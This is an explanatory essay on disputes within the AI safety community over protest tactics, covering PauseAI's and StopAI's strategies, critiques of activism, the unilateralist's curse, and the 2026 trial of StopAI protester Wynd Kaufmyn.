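# Disputes within the AI safety community over protest and disruptive tactics

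## How protest came to AI safety, and Holly Elmore's case for it

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, campaigners, funders and forum writers who work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, including human extinction. Many of them come from two overlapping movements: effective altruism (EA), whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and the rationalist movement, whose members try to reason well. Community members argue mostly on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. Since 2023 they have been arguing about whether demonstrating outside AI companies helps or damages the cause, and whether protesters should ever break the law.

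Before 2023, the AI safety community rarely discussed protest. Technical researchers worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, while others sought influence quietly by taking jobs at AI companies or advising governments. Almost nobody tried to slow the technology down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected the reasons she had heard for this. Some were strategic. People expected careful companies to slow down first and hand the lead to reckless ones, thought global coordination was hopeless, and wanted to protect the safety community's friendships with AI developers. Other reasons seemed less respectable to her. Getting in the way of someone else's project felt hostile, and the words "slow down AI" made people think of sabotage or terrorism rather than lobbying. Grace was unsure how much should be done to slow AI, but she was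 bothered by the double standard of people who would happily spend fifteen years trying to design a safe superhuman machine yet thought it absurdly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one.

Three months later the subject was in the newspapers. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures. The labs did not pause, but the demand was now public and anyone could take it up.

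Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. Its first public action, according to PauseAI's *About Us* page, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's list of past protests has fourteen for 2023, six of them in London, including two that were not officially its own.

In the United States the organiser was Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had helped run Harvard's effective altruism (EA) group and was then researching wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the EA movement. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she recalled that after the pause letter she saw an approach "that wasn't being tried". She left her job, and in July 2023 she asked donors on the project-funding website Manifund for $85,000 to spend six months organising a popular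 movement for a moratorium. She wrote there that environmentalism draws its political strength from people who aren't experts but understand the main issues and vote on them, and that AI safety had no such "medium-information voter". She meant to create some. She also admitted that she most lacked expertise in machine learning. Her protests grew into PauseAI US, which is legally separate from the Dutch organisation.

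The first large joint effort came on 21 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. *TOMORROW*, a LessWrong post, announced protests at seven locations in six countries, including San Francisco, The Hague, Melbourne and Ottawa. The organisers wanted governments to forbid companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with limits that would apply before training began. In San Francisco, 30 to 40 people came. One of them commented on the post that he already knew about 80% of the others from the local rationalist and EA scene, and that he saw no sign yet of an independent protest movement. Elmore put the cash cost of such an event at about $2,000, but the same participant thought $10,000 or more was more accurate once the protesters' time was counted.

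### The September 2023 essay

Elmore had explained the reasoning behind this a month earlier in an essay on the EA Forum. She used "Pause" to mean an indefinite global halt to developing the most capable AI models, until it is safe to continue.

She began with a distinction that animal advocates make between the inside game and the outside game. The inside game is working within the system they want to change, for example as company employees or government advisers, and the outside game is putting pressure on that system from outside. The AI safety community had played the inside game almost exclusively. Elmore thought this was because there was no public to appeal to while extinction by AI sounded like science fiction. ChatGPT had changed that by moving the subject into the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public and politicians treat as respectable. So half of the available tactics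 had become usable, but almost nobody was using them. By the standards of effective altruists, who look for important work that others neglect, this was a large opportunity even if advocacy succeeded only occasionally.

Elmore cited the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and Prohibition as evidence that protest sometimes succeeds. She conceded that cause and effect are hard to prove in such cases. Her examples are also all movements that won, so they do not show how often movements win.

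Her main evidence came from her old field. The Humane League, an animal charity that effective altruists admire, negotiates with food companies for reforms such as larger cages. Direct Action Everywhere, a more radical group, enters factory farms at night, takes animals away and films what it finds. Elmore claimed that companies sign agreements with negotiators more readily when the alternative is dealing with a group like Direct Action Everywhere. Elmore (2023) had complained in a comment on her funding proposal that even people who worked on animal welfare did not appreciate how much the cage campaigns depended on louder groups. When people told her they would rather have "a Humane League for AI" than public advocacy, she pointed out that the Humane League holds protests.

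Elmore argued that public pressure would also give AI safety advocates more leverage. Outside testers such as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) examined new models with the companies' permission and had to worry about losing it. If voters demanded tests, she reasoned, the companies would need the testers more than the testers needed them. A legislator with worried constituents could ask for a stronger bill and concede less to the industry. Public pressure could be useful even if it produced clumsy rules, because the aim was delay. American agencies took 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental impact assessment, and a delay of a few years mattered a good deal to people who thought catastrophe might be five years away.

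All of this depends on the pressure hurting the companies and not the moderates. But one reader of the essay had campaigned for a ban on fur farming, and people who heard about his work often told him they disliked "our" tactics. They meant spilling paint on fur coats, which his organisation had never done. The comparison is also limited because a food company can buy larger cages and stay in business, whereas an AI company that accepts a Pause gives up what it exists to do, so it has less reason to settle with the moderates.

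Elmore next argued for shifting the burden of proof. Companies could go ahead until somebody showed that their product was too dangerous, and she wanted them to have to show first that it was safe. She thought a campaign for a Pause could bring this about even without winning a Pause, because once discussion of AI starts from "don't build it yet", a licensing system or a costly safety rule looks like a compromise.

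Elmore chose the word "Pause" for practical reasons. A slogan has to be short and do little harm if misunderstood. "Align AI" needs a long explanation, and a legislator who only half understood it could write a harmful law. "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything. "Pause AI" is hard to misread in a dangerous way. It also suits people worried about jobs, misinformation or extinction, since none of them loses if development stops. And it addresses outsiders' confusion about why people so afraid of a technology would take jobs building it.

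Polls gave Elmore reason to think the public would listen. In the week after the open letter, YouGov found that 58 to 61% of American adults favoured a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51%. In August 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 76% worried about extinction from machine intelligence and 82% wanted to go slowly and deliberately. Support for a pause varied by up to ten points on nearly the same question, so the individual figures are rough, but even the lowest was a majority.

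### The objections she answered and the one she conceded

The objection Elmore had heard most often was that protesters would undermine insiders' work. AI companies would stop cooperating with safety researchers, or an uncouth newcomer would upset years of careful diplomacy in Washington. She agreed that this could happen but thought the argument had been stronger when the community was tiny and its subject obscure, because one member's conduct then reflected on everyone. In her view, by late 2023 too many people had opinions about AI risk for any one group to discredit the idea. She argued the point again that autumn in a dialogue with Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety.

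Others complained that the protesters' demands were vague or unrealistic. Elmore replied that legislatures settle the wording of laws through bargaining, and campaigners do not control the result. In her view, advocates can make clear what a law should achieve and show that voters want it. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about vagueness but a weaker one to the complaint about realism, because a clear demand can still have no chance of being adopted.

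Elmore conceded that politicisation was a danger. She asked readers to imagine Donald Trump announcing that he wanted to "Pause AI". The phrase would become partisan overnight, and people who disliked Trump would drift towards the other side. She thought little could be done to prevent this beyond building a coalition too mixed to pigeonhole, and she expected AI to become a partisan issue whether or not her side took part. At least one commenter thought she passed over the problem too quickly. Members of both American parties were then saying sensible things about AI, and the commenter wanted to protect that.

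### How the 2023 predictions have fared

Trump took the opposite side. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that he has pushed back against slowing AI down for fear of giving China an advantage. But the partisan split Elmore feared has not appeared among voters. In a poll that ended on 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, against 71% of Democrats and 59% of independents. Few Americans think that either party handles the issue better. Trump opposes a slowdown while most of his own party's voters say AI is moving too fast, and that disagreement may not last.

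Public opinion seems to have changed little since Elmore first made her case, though changes in the poll questions make comparison difficult. In the latest poll, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the first group at 63% in February. Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development over a race with countries like China, close to the 82% of 2023. None of these pollsters asked about stopping AI development, and people can think it is moving too fast without wanting a halt.

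It is harder to credit any of this to protest, because YouGov found a majority in favor of a pause in the spring of 2023, weeks before PauseAI existed. The polls support Elmore's premise that the public was receptive, but they are not evidence that demonstrations made it so.

She also predicted that if the community changed nothing, the companies would control the story, people would become attached to AI products and lose interest in pausing, and insiders would never gain the influence they hoped to earn by cooperating. These predictions can't be strictly tested, because some people did change course. But so few did that the years since have been fairly close to the scenario she described, and the public stayed worried anyway. Ortutay and Sanders even report leaders of frontier AI companies calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. At least on the first two points, she seems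 to have been too pessimistic about what would happen without a mass movement.

Her expectation that protest would bring in new people has held up better. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI's British chapter marched through London with Pull the Plug and other grassroots groups, from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) claimed that more than 300 people marched and that it was the largest protest ever to focus on AI. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, an independent report, also estimated 300 at the peak, and added that this was tiny compared with London's big marches for other causes.

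### PauseAI's 2026 case for a movement

So a large majority is worried about AI, but only a few hundred people have protested in the street. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 essay by da Rui and Fournes, starts from this gap. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, and the essay is also an appeal for money. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and expected to run out of funds in October.

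Da Rui and Fournes ask the reader to imagine an expert briefing a member of the European Parliament. The MEP is convinced but does nothing, because she has something to lose by acting and no voter has ever written to her about the issue. They say they encountered this at a conference they held in Brussels, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. She lacked a constituency, meaning voters organised well enough for a politician to see and count them. Elmore had also written about constituent pressure, but she mainly emphasised changing what people regard as reasonable. Da Rui and Fournes think the concern already exists but isn't organised enough. They want local groups whose leaders train more leaders, under a charter that lets the central organisation withdraw the PauseAI name from a chapter that departs from it.

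Da Rui and Fournes also give protest a different purpose. They borrow four roles from the movement strategist Bill Moyer: the Citizen, who makes a concern respectable; the Reformer, who works inside institutions; the Change Agent, who organises the public; and the Rebel, who forces an issue onto the agenda by defiance. They cast PauseAI as the Change Agent. Its marches are meant to show how many supporters it has and how serious they are. It avoids the Rebel's role, which would suit StopAI, the San Francisco group that took up civil disobedience in 2024. Elmore's animal-advocacy argument had relied on somebody being willing to play the Rebel. Da Rui and Fournes agree that radicals stretch the Overton window, but they want others to do it, and they warn that association with violence could be catastrophic for the movement if they were slow to act on it.

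One LessWrong reader pointed out that the American government had banned the AI model Fable with no visible public constituency asking for it. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never act without one. But he maintained that a lasting, internationally coordinated Pause needs a counterweight to the powerful interests it goes against, and that a decision one executive makes overnight can be undone by another. Another reader, who had been on the London march, disputed the essay's claim that people worried about present-day harms had come round to a pause "of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. This reader said that nobody had changed their mind and that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand, and complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction at all. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are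 much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. So Elmore's broad coalition does bring in new people, but PauseAI has to work to keep them focused on its subject.

The sharpest objection was that the essay said almost nothing about PauseAI US. Da Rui and Fournes mentioned it only in a note, as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". A commenter whom Elmore had publicly criticised replied that nobody could judge PauseAI without looking at PauseAI US, and that a history that skipped how the two had grown up together was neither complete nor candid, especially in a request for funds. Another reader doubted that anything short of a new name would stop the public from crediting or blaming each group for what the other did. As a third commenter pointed out, most frontier AI comes from the United States, where PauseAI does not operate, so PauseAI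 US was the organisation best placed to build the constituency that PauseAI's leaders describe. PauseAI broke with PauseAI US in 2026. PauseAI's staff answered the comments by saying that Fournes knew the history best and would reply when he was back from leave. PauseAI's *About Us* page listed Elmore among the heads of its national chapters.

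## The case against protest: credibility, honesty and acting alone

Most people who argue against AI safety protests share the protesters' fears but object to the method. Some have been to a demonstration, and several would like AI development to go more slowly.

### Slogans and honesty

Rob Miles went to Elmore's protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023 with a sign that read "Careful Now". He wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign. A few weeks later the LessWrong user jacobjacob, who was trying to decide what to think of such protests, brought Elmore and Miles together for the *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (2023).

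Miles thought there was at least a 20% chance that any policy he shouted for would make things worse, so shouting for it felt "almost dishonest". Elmore answered that a slogan can leave out detail and still be true. "Pause AI" doesn't specify how long a pause should last or how it would work, but people still take from it the broader message that AI is dangerous and that not building it is an option they could support.

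This is a good answer for someone who believes the broad claim. But Miles thought most existing AI was good for people, and worried that listeners would think "Pause AI" covered useful, limited systems too. Elmore said she did want to pause both development and deployment until developers could show that it was safe to continue, so the slogan fit her position but not his. Short messages can also be misunderstood. At Meta, she had wanted to say only that the company shouldn't release its model weights, the files that let anyone run a copy of a model. Somebody on Twitter thought she was claiming that foreign companies couldn't build models as good, and implied that she was racist.

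Miles also worried that campaigning distorts the campaigner's own thinking. He compared careful thinking to semiconductor manufacturing, where no dust can be allowed to reach the product, and politics to mud wrestling, and he doubted that anyone could do both at once. He thought a campaigner phrases something persuasively, forgets why, and ends up believing the distorted version. Switching between a truthful mode and a political mode didn't seem safe to him, because he didn't trust the human mind to keep them separate. Elmore, who like Miles had little evidence beyond introspection, thought people could switch, and that rationalists were too afraid that a single lapse would end their ability to seek the truth.

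By the end, Miles accepted that pausing would be better than not pausing. He still wasn't convinced that campaigning for a pause would be better than not campaigning, because politics is chaotic and people get few chances to test their theories about it. This doubt applies to quiet work too. Miles first offered more alignment research as a fairly safe bet, then admitted that even explaining the danger to AI companies might backfire, since it also tells them how powerful the technology could be. If nobody can tell whether political action helps or harms, insiders have no more reason for confidence than demonstrators. Miles finished by saying that he still didn't want to do advocacy himself but wanted somebody to do it.

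### Looking like activists

In December 2024, a LessWrong writer urged PauseAI to change nearly everything it did. The writer shared the group's goal and thought the members they had met were good and thoughtful people, but argued that the public now associates activists with ruined paintings, blocked roads and lies about opponents. PauseAI does none of these things, but its placards and slogans resemble those of groups that do, and the writer expected this resemblance to make people distrust arguments about AI risk. The post was not based on polls or experiments, and one reader found too little analysis in it to change their mind about anything.

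Critics sometimes misremember what protesters did. One critic wrote on the EA Forum that PauseAI describes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, as evil. When other readers asked for evidence, the critic went back to a video and found protesters chanting that OpenAI "sucks" and that Amodei was "reckless". The critic still thought the chants were juvenile, while another reader thought they were pretty tame for a protest.

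An OpenAI employee, giving a personal view in the EA Forum's debate about a pause, was more concerned about experts than about the general public. The employee imagined two futures. In one, the AI safety community becomes the place where the best young machine learning researchers go to talk about the models, much like early hacker culture, and when the public demands regulation there are plenty of competent people to make it work. In the other, the community resembles environmentalism. It reaches more people but drives away many of the most competent, and its members start to oppose useful safety research, as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. Someone had already called one of the employee's friends, a machine learning researcher, "worse than Hitler".

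The employee admitted that both pictures were caricatures, and one reader offered the opposite ones. In the reader's version, the expert community might make slow progress on technical problems while drawing more talent into building dangerous systems, and the environmentalist one might win national laws and the equivalent of the hundreds of billions of dollars that went into clean technology. The employee liked this version but answered that alignment research is much harder to speed up with money than solar panel development, so a culture of clear thinking might be worth more to AI safety than it was to the climate movement. This is a fair point, but it assumes that a few hundred demonstrators can set the culture for everyone else.

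In response to the comparison with climate protest, a commenter on the EA Forum also complained that PauseAI was copying the climate movement's methods without the scientific consensus behind them. The commenter likened an AI blockade to an Extinction Rebellion protest in the middle of the nineteenth century, and expected passers-by to see a caricature of a doomsayer. The commenter is right that AI campaigners lack the scientific agreement climate campaigners can point to, but the prediction about passers-by looks weaker, given how many Americans now tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast.

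Some people who don't want to be seen with activists are still glad that activists exist. One LessWrong commenter thought that PauseAI had the wrong policy and that sensible AI safety people should keep their distance from it. But he also believed that every successful nonviolent movement, including Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's, had a more radical fringe that its moderates disavowed. This applies Elmore's argument about animal charities to governments, which have more reason to compromise if ignoring the moderates sends recruits to the radicals. Another reader pointed out that King's own campaigns used sit-ins and marches that obstructed streets. The commenter agreed, and instead drew the line between destructive action and nonviolent obstruction. This matters for AI protest because it puts blockades among the tactics of the moderates in his example, not those of the fringe. His argument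 also relies only on movements that succeeded, a weakness it shares with Elmore's 2023 essay.

### Access to companies, and making enemies

AI safety researchers often need company staff to talk to them, while protesters stand outside those people's offices telling them to stop. Shlegeris (2025) works at Redwood Research, where he designs cheap safety measures and tries to persuade AI companies to adopt them. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he writes that company staff know their own systems well enough to notice if he bluffs, and that he expects to change his mind when he talks to them. Campaigners for a Pause mostly address politicians and members of the public who know much less, which he thinks makes many campaigners sloppy and leads them to repeat slogans in support of their side.

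Shlegeris didn't claim that this makes moderates right about strategy. He agreed that they can grow too friendly with the companies, and thought that working at one poses substantial risks to a person's judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing shaped the rationalist movement and who wants AI development stopped, went further in the comments. He pointed to two forecasts that moderates had taken seriously, a median date of 2050 for human-level AI and a 5% risk of catastrophe. He thought the forecasters had drifted towards whatever sounded reasonable in their social circle. Another commenter replied that Shlegeris was defending only moderate strategies, not moderate beliefs.

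Another reader compared the argument to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Small technical changes get quick, well-informed feedback partly because they are easier questions. A PauseAI volunteer who had worked in machine learning also objected to how campaigners were portrayed. He said a recent PauseAI campaign had focused on specific safety-testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and that its organisers had considered how the company's staff would feel about it. But he conceded that he struggled to have real two-way conversations with people at the leading companies. His experience supports Shlegeris's point about what protesters miss. It doesn't show that protesters have caused anyone else to lose access, and Shlegeris gives no example of a company shutting out a safety researcher because of a demonstration.

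The political worry is that a movement will escape its founders' control. Leicht (2025), in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argued that complicated fears about losing control of AI won't bring out large crowds by themselves, so organisers will have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. Those causes are easier to campaign on and could take over the movement. Useful AI policy also keeps changing with the technology. For example, Leicht thought a threshold based on training computation would already have been unworkable by 2025. Movements are bad at changing their demands because supporters see it as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction going down.

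PauseAI can partly answer this, because "pause until it is safe" doesn't go out of date as quickly as a computing threshold. The vagueness that bothered Miles is useful here. Leicht would reply that politicians can satisfy a vague demand with a law that does very little. The Australian estimate that many recruits come to PauseAI with other grievances supports his concern that people with other causes could take over the movement.

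Leicht also feared that organisers would damage the public support that AI safety already has. In 2025, 99 American senators voted down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. He thought they did so because the opposition looked like a real popular revolt, led by figures such as Steve Bannon, and that the ban's supporters could have dismissed the revolt if safety donors had visibly organised it. But PauseAI also took part in that fight. Leicht says this did no damage because its contribution was tiny next to Bannon's. He may be right, but that leaves him with no example of the damage he feared. He would prefer narrow groups that speak for people with a specific stake, such as young people, workers or artists.

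Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that he had heard similar warnings about "downside risks" and that they were wrong. His organisation, ControlAI, had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 of them had backed its campaign, which is explicit about extinction and superintelligence. This is good evidence that a blunt message doesn't put politicians off, but weaker evidence about protest, because ControlAI reached them with cold emails.

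A campaign can also do harm by persuading people that they are enemies. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, Critch (2026) argued that groups that expect to have to destroy each other stop looking for deals that would suit both. He thought activists were especially prone to encouraging enmity because stories about enemies attract attention. His public example was a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War, that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch believed such talk raises the risk from AI, but he tried to show only one way it could.

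Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that hostility can be one-sided, and that a group that fails to notice it has an enemy may be worse off than one that does. Another said that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity are enemies if they won't stop, whatever their intentions. A third also wanted AI developers to stop, but thought calling them enemies was an incompetent way to achieve that, because someone who is called a murderer stops listening or decides he may as well act like one, rather than doubting his work. Protesters can follow this advice and keep protesting, because a placard can accuse a company of recklessness without calling its staff evil.

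### The unilateralist's curse

In 2023 someone asked on the EA Forum why nobody was taking direct action to pause AI, and suggested tactics ranging from pickets and roadblocks to sabotaging computing equipment. A commenter thought this might be a case of the unilateralist's curse. In the commenter's hypothetical example, many LessWrong readers consider blockading OpenAI's offices. Most decide against it because it could turn OpenAI's engineers against safety work, polarise the issue or make AI alignment look crazy. A few expect good effects, so they go ahead despite the majority's judgement.

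The name comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine a group in which any one person could carry out some act, and each person wants to do it only if it is good for everyone. Each person's estimate of the act's value is the true value plus a random error independent of other people's errors. If each person has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the probability that at least one of *N* people makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

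Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person will think the act good only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that all of them judge it correctly is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten people, that chance is 82%. This happens even though nobody is selfish and their estimates are correct on average. If the true value is −2, a person must overestimate it by more than 2 to think the act good, so the chance that someone goes ahead is only 11% with five people, but it is 90% with a hundred.

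Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their information before deciding. They can also set a higher bar for acting. If acts are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values vary as much as people's errors in estimating them, each of four people should act only when their estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. In the example, this cuts the chance that any of them takes the harmful act from 50% to 9%. Or people can vote and accept the result. A majority of five people would approve the harmful act only 3% of the time.

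This model fits protest in that many people could act. A blockade takes several people, which gives some protection against one person's misjudgment, but among a hundred people considering an act worth −1, about sixteen would wrongly approve of it, enough to block a door. It is more doubtful that their judgments are independent, since members of the AI safety community read the same two forums and often the same few authors. If everyone made exactly the same error, the chance of a mistaken protest would stay at 16% regardless of the group's size.

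Shared errors also make the majority less reliable. Suppose a protest would be worth +1, but a distaste for protest shared by the whole community lowers every estimate by 2. The estimates now centre on −1, so the probabilities are the same as before, but going ahead is now the right decision. A majority of five would approve the protest 3% of the time, whereas it would happen 58% of the time if any one of them could act alone, so in this case letting individuals act alone leads to the right decision more often than a vote.

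There is some evidence of such a distaste. Miles admitted to a feeling that "advocacy is dumb", which he didn't fully endorse, and guessed that many LessWrong readers shared it. The commenter who featured the dialogue on LessWrong agreed, and thought much of the feeling was bias. Below the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reader made the general point with the example of a guru followed by 90% of the population. The followers' apparent consensus is one opinion counted many times. The reader recommended that people form views independently and then act on the whole range of them.

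The post argued that people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone, including loyalty to friends and the risk of losing funding or promotion. Elmore similarly thought in 2023 that the biggest obstacle to AI safety advocacy was people's fear for their job prospects, though she didn't know whether the fear was justified. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have done more good than harm through history, if other pressures made people too timid. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against doing so. They also suggest that the vote might include everyone an act affects, not only those able to carry it out. For AI protest, that would mean asking the public as well as LessWrong users.

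The curse is also milder when people can reverse a mistake, but a protest may leave a bad first impression that lasts. The commenter who raised the curse thought it applied less to fossil fuel protests, because there have been so many that one more is unlikely to set the tone, and because experts already agree about the underlying problem. By the same reasoning, the danger was greatest for the earliest AI protests and shrinks as they become familiar.

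Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that society already has institutions to catch many individual mistakes, and that the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and small chances of enormous harm. His example of all three was future AI. Protest is old, and police, courts and journalists are used to dealing with it. His warning therefore applies more strongly to the AI companies that protesters target, since the company most optimistic about safety can go ahead whatever the others think.

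One rule that Bostrom and colleagues propose is to defer to existing laws where doing so would lift the unilateralist's curse. This counts fairly clearly against a blockade, because if everyone defers to the law against obstructing a doorway, the decision is no longer left to whoever is most optimistic about obstructing it. The rule doesn't help with a lawful march, which anyone may call, so the organisers still have to ask people who disagree with them and decide how much of that disagreement is distaste for protest.

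## Where to draw the line: PauseAI, StopAI and PauseAI US

People who agree that AI safety needs protest have fallen out over how to protest. StopAI formed in 2024 because of a disagreement about breaking the law, and PauseAI disowned the leaders of PauseAI US in 2026 because of a disagreement about personal attacks.

### StopAI's plan

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter belonged to PauseAI before they founded StopAI in San Francisco. Reichstadter already had experience of civil disobedience. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), in 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside a Florida mayor's offices, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. The technology blog Techdirt traces StopAI's methods to the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. In its written proposal,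 StopAI asks governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, whereas PauseAI wants only a pause.

StopAI set out its plan on the EA Forum in October 2024. From noon on 21 October, members would sit in front of the gate of an OpenAI office until the police arrested them. After their release they would return and repeat the blockade, until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would plead the necessity defence, the claim that an offence was justified because it prevented a greater harm. In its press release, StopAI claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The StopAI organiser who posted the release, however, thought that a blockade could be a nuisance to OpenAI and attract attention, but that stopping AI would take many other communities working to restrict the data, labour and hardware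 behind it.

The organiser also said that members would testify about harms OpenAI was already causing, not only about extinction. That makes legal sense, because extinction at an unknown date is hard to present as an emergency. California's standard jury instruction on necessity requires defendants to prove, among other things, that they acted in an emergency and had no adequate legal alternative. Present harms such as disinformation are easier to prove, but people can fight those with lawsuits and legislation. PauseAI also makes it harder for a StopAI defendant to argue that there was no legal alternative, because its members campaign against the same danger without breaking the law.

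StopAI hoped that an acquittal would leave it free to go on blocking OpenAI's doors. A forum user who had been a law clerk in an appeal court said it probably wouldn't, because a trial court's acquittal generally doesn't bind other courts. Since the prosecution can't appeal against an acquittal, the case would never reach a court that could set a binding precedent. Even with such a precedent, the police could drag protesters away and OpenAI could sue them for damages. The former clerk thought an acquittal might, however, discourage prosecutors from bringing similar cases. The organiser replied that they had never expected a free pass and hadn't thought about a lawsuit from OpenAI.

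### Why PauseAI stays within the law

PauseAI accepts only lawful protest. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* gives two main reasons. The organisation wants citizens, politicians and the industry to agree on a pause, so it needs all of them to trust it. It also wants to offer frightened people who have lost faith in democracy a lawful way to act and some hope of success, because it worries that some of them may turn to violence.

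This is a strong argument against violence but a weaker one against a sit-in. Someone who sits in a doorway, waits for the police and then explains herself to a jury hasn't obviously given up on democracy. A more practical reason for PauseAI to keep its distance from StopAI is that outsiders confuse the two. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) profiled both groups for Fortune after the attack on Sam Altman's home, and its headline described them as "anti-AI groups facing questions". PauseAI faced those questions despite its rule, though the rule gave it a good answer.

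A hunger strike is legal but far more extreme than a march. In September 2025 Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him and call for an end to the technology's development. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Reichstadter lasted 30 days and never heard from Amodei.

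### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

On 22 February 2025, StopAI members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026), officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused. They could have protested lawfully at almost the same spot, so they can't easily argue that breaking the law was their only way to be heard. They would have to argue that shutting the door itself prevented harm, but closing one office for a few hours does little to prevent extinction.

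One of the protesters was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years. She, Kirchner and Reichstadter were due to go on trial in November 2025, but the court postponed the case. Levy (2025), reporting for the radio station KALW, quoted Reichstadter as saying outside the courthouse that he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes" because his children's lives were at stake. Kaufmyn later became the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco.

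Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue a necessity defence and had subpoenaed Altman to testify, but the court quashed the subpoena. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that when the trial opened, Kaufmyn still didn't know whether the judge would allow the defence. She guessed that the trial would last about ten days with it and less without it. She faced up to a year in jail but expected about 30 days.

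In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Mishaan said that the judge, Michael Begert, dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on First Amendment (free speech) grounds. The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, beginning on 14 August. California's rules on jail credit cut this to seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The court also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

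It isn't clear whether Begert allowed the jury to acquit her on grounds of necessity. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli report, says the jury was not convinced that her fears justified breaking the law, which suggests that jurors considered the question. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for the defence as an expert witness, and Kaufmyn said his testimony was why the verdict surprised her. But a judge can hear an expert and still tell the jury to disregard necessity, and Gazetteer SF's account of the verdict doesn't mention the defence. Either the jurors considered necessity and rejected it despite Russell's testimony, or StopAI has yet to get the test it wanted.

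StopAI's prospects on appeal don't look good either. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, a commentary by the law firm Duane Morris, describes an animal rights activist who lost on necessity but won on a related point. A law professor and a former prosecutor had both told him beforehand that his plan was legal. The court held that he should have been allowed to tell the jury this, because an honest mistake about the law can be a defence to a crime that requires a specific intent. One such crime is trespass with intent to interfere with a business, of which Kaufmyn was also convicted. So a protester who sincerely believes in the necessity defence might escape conviction on that charge even if the defence itself fails, though that belief becomes harder to hold in good faith each time a court rejects necessity.

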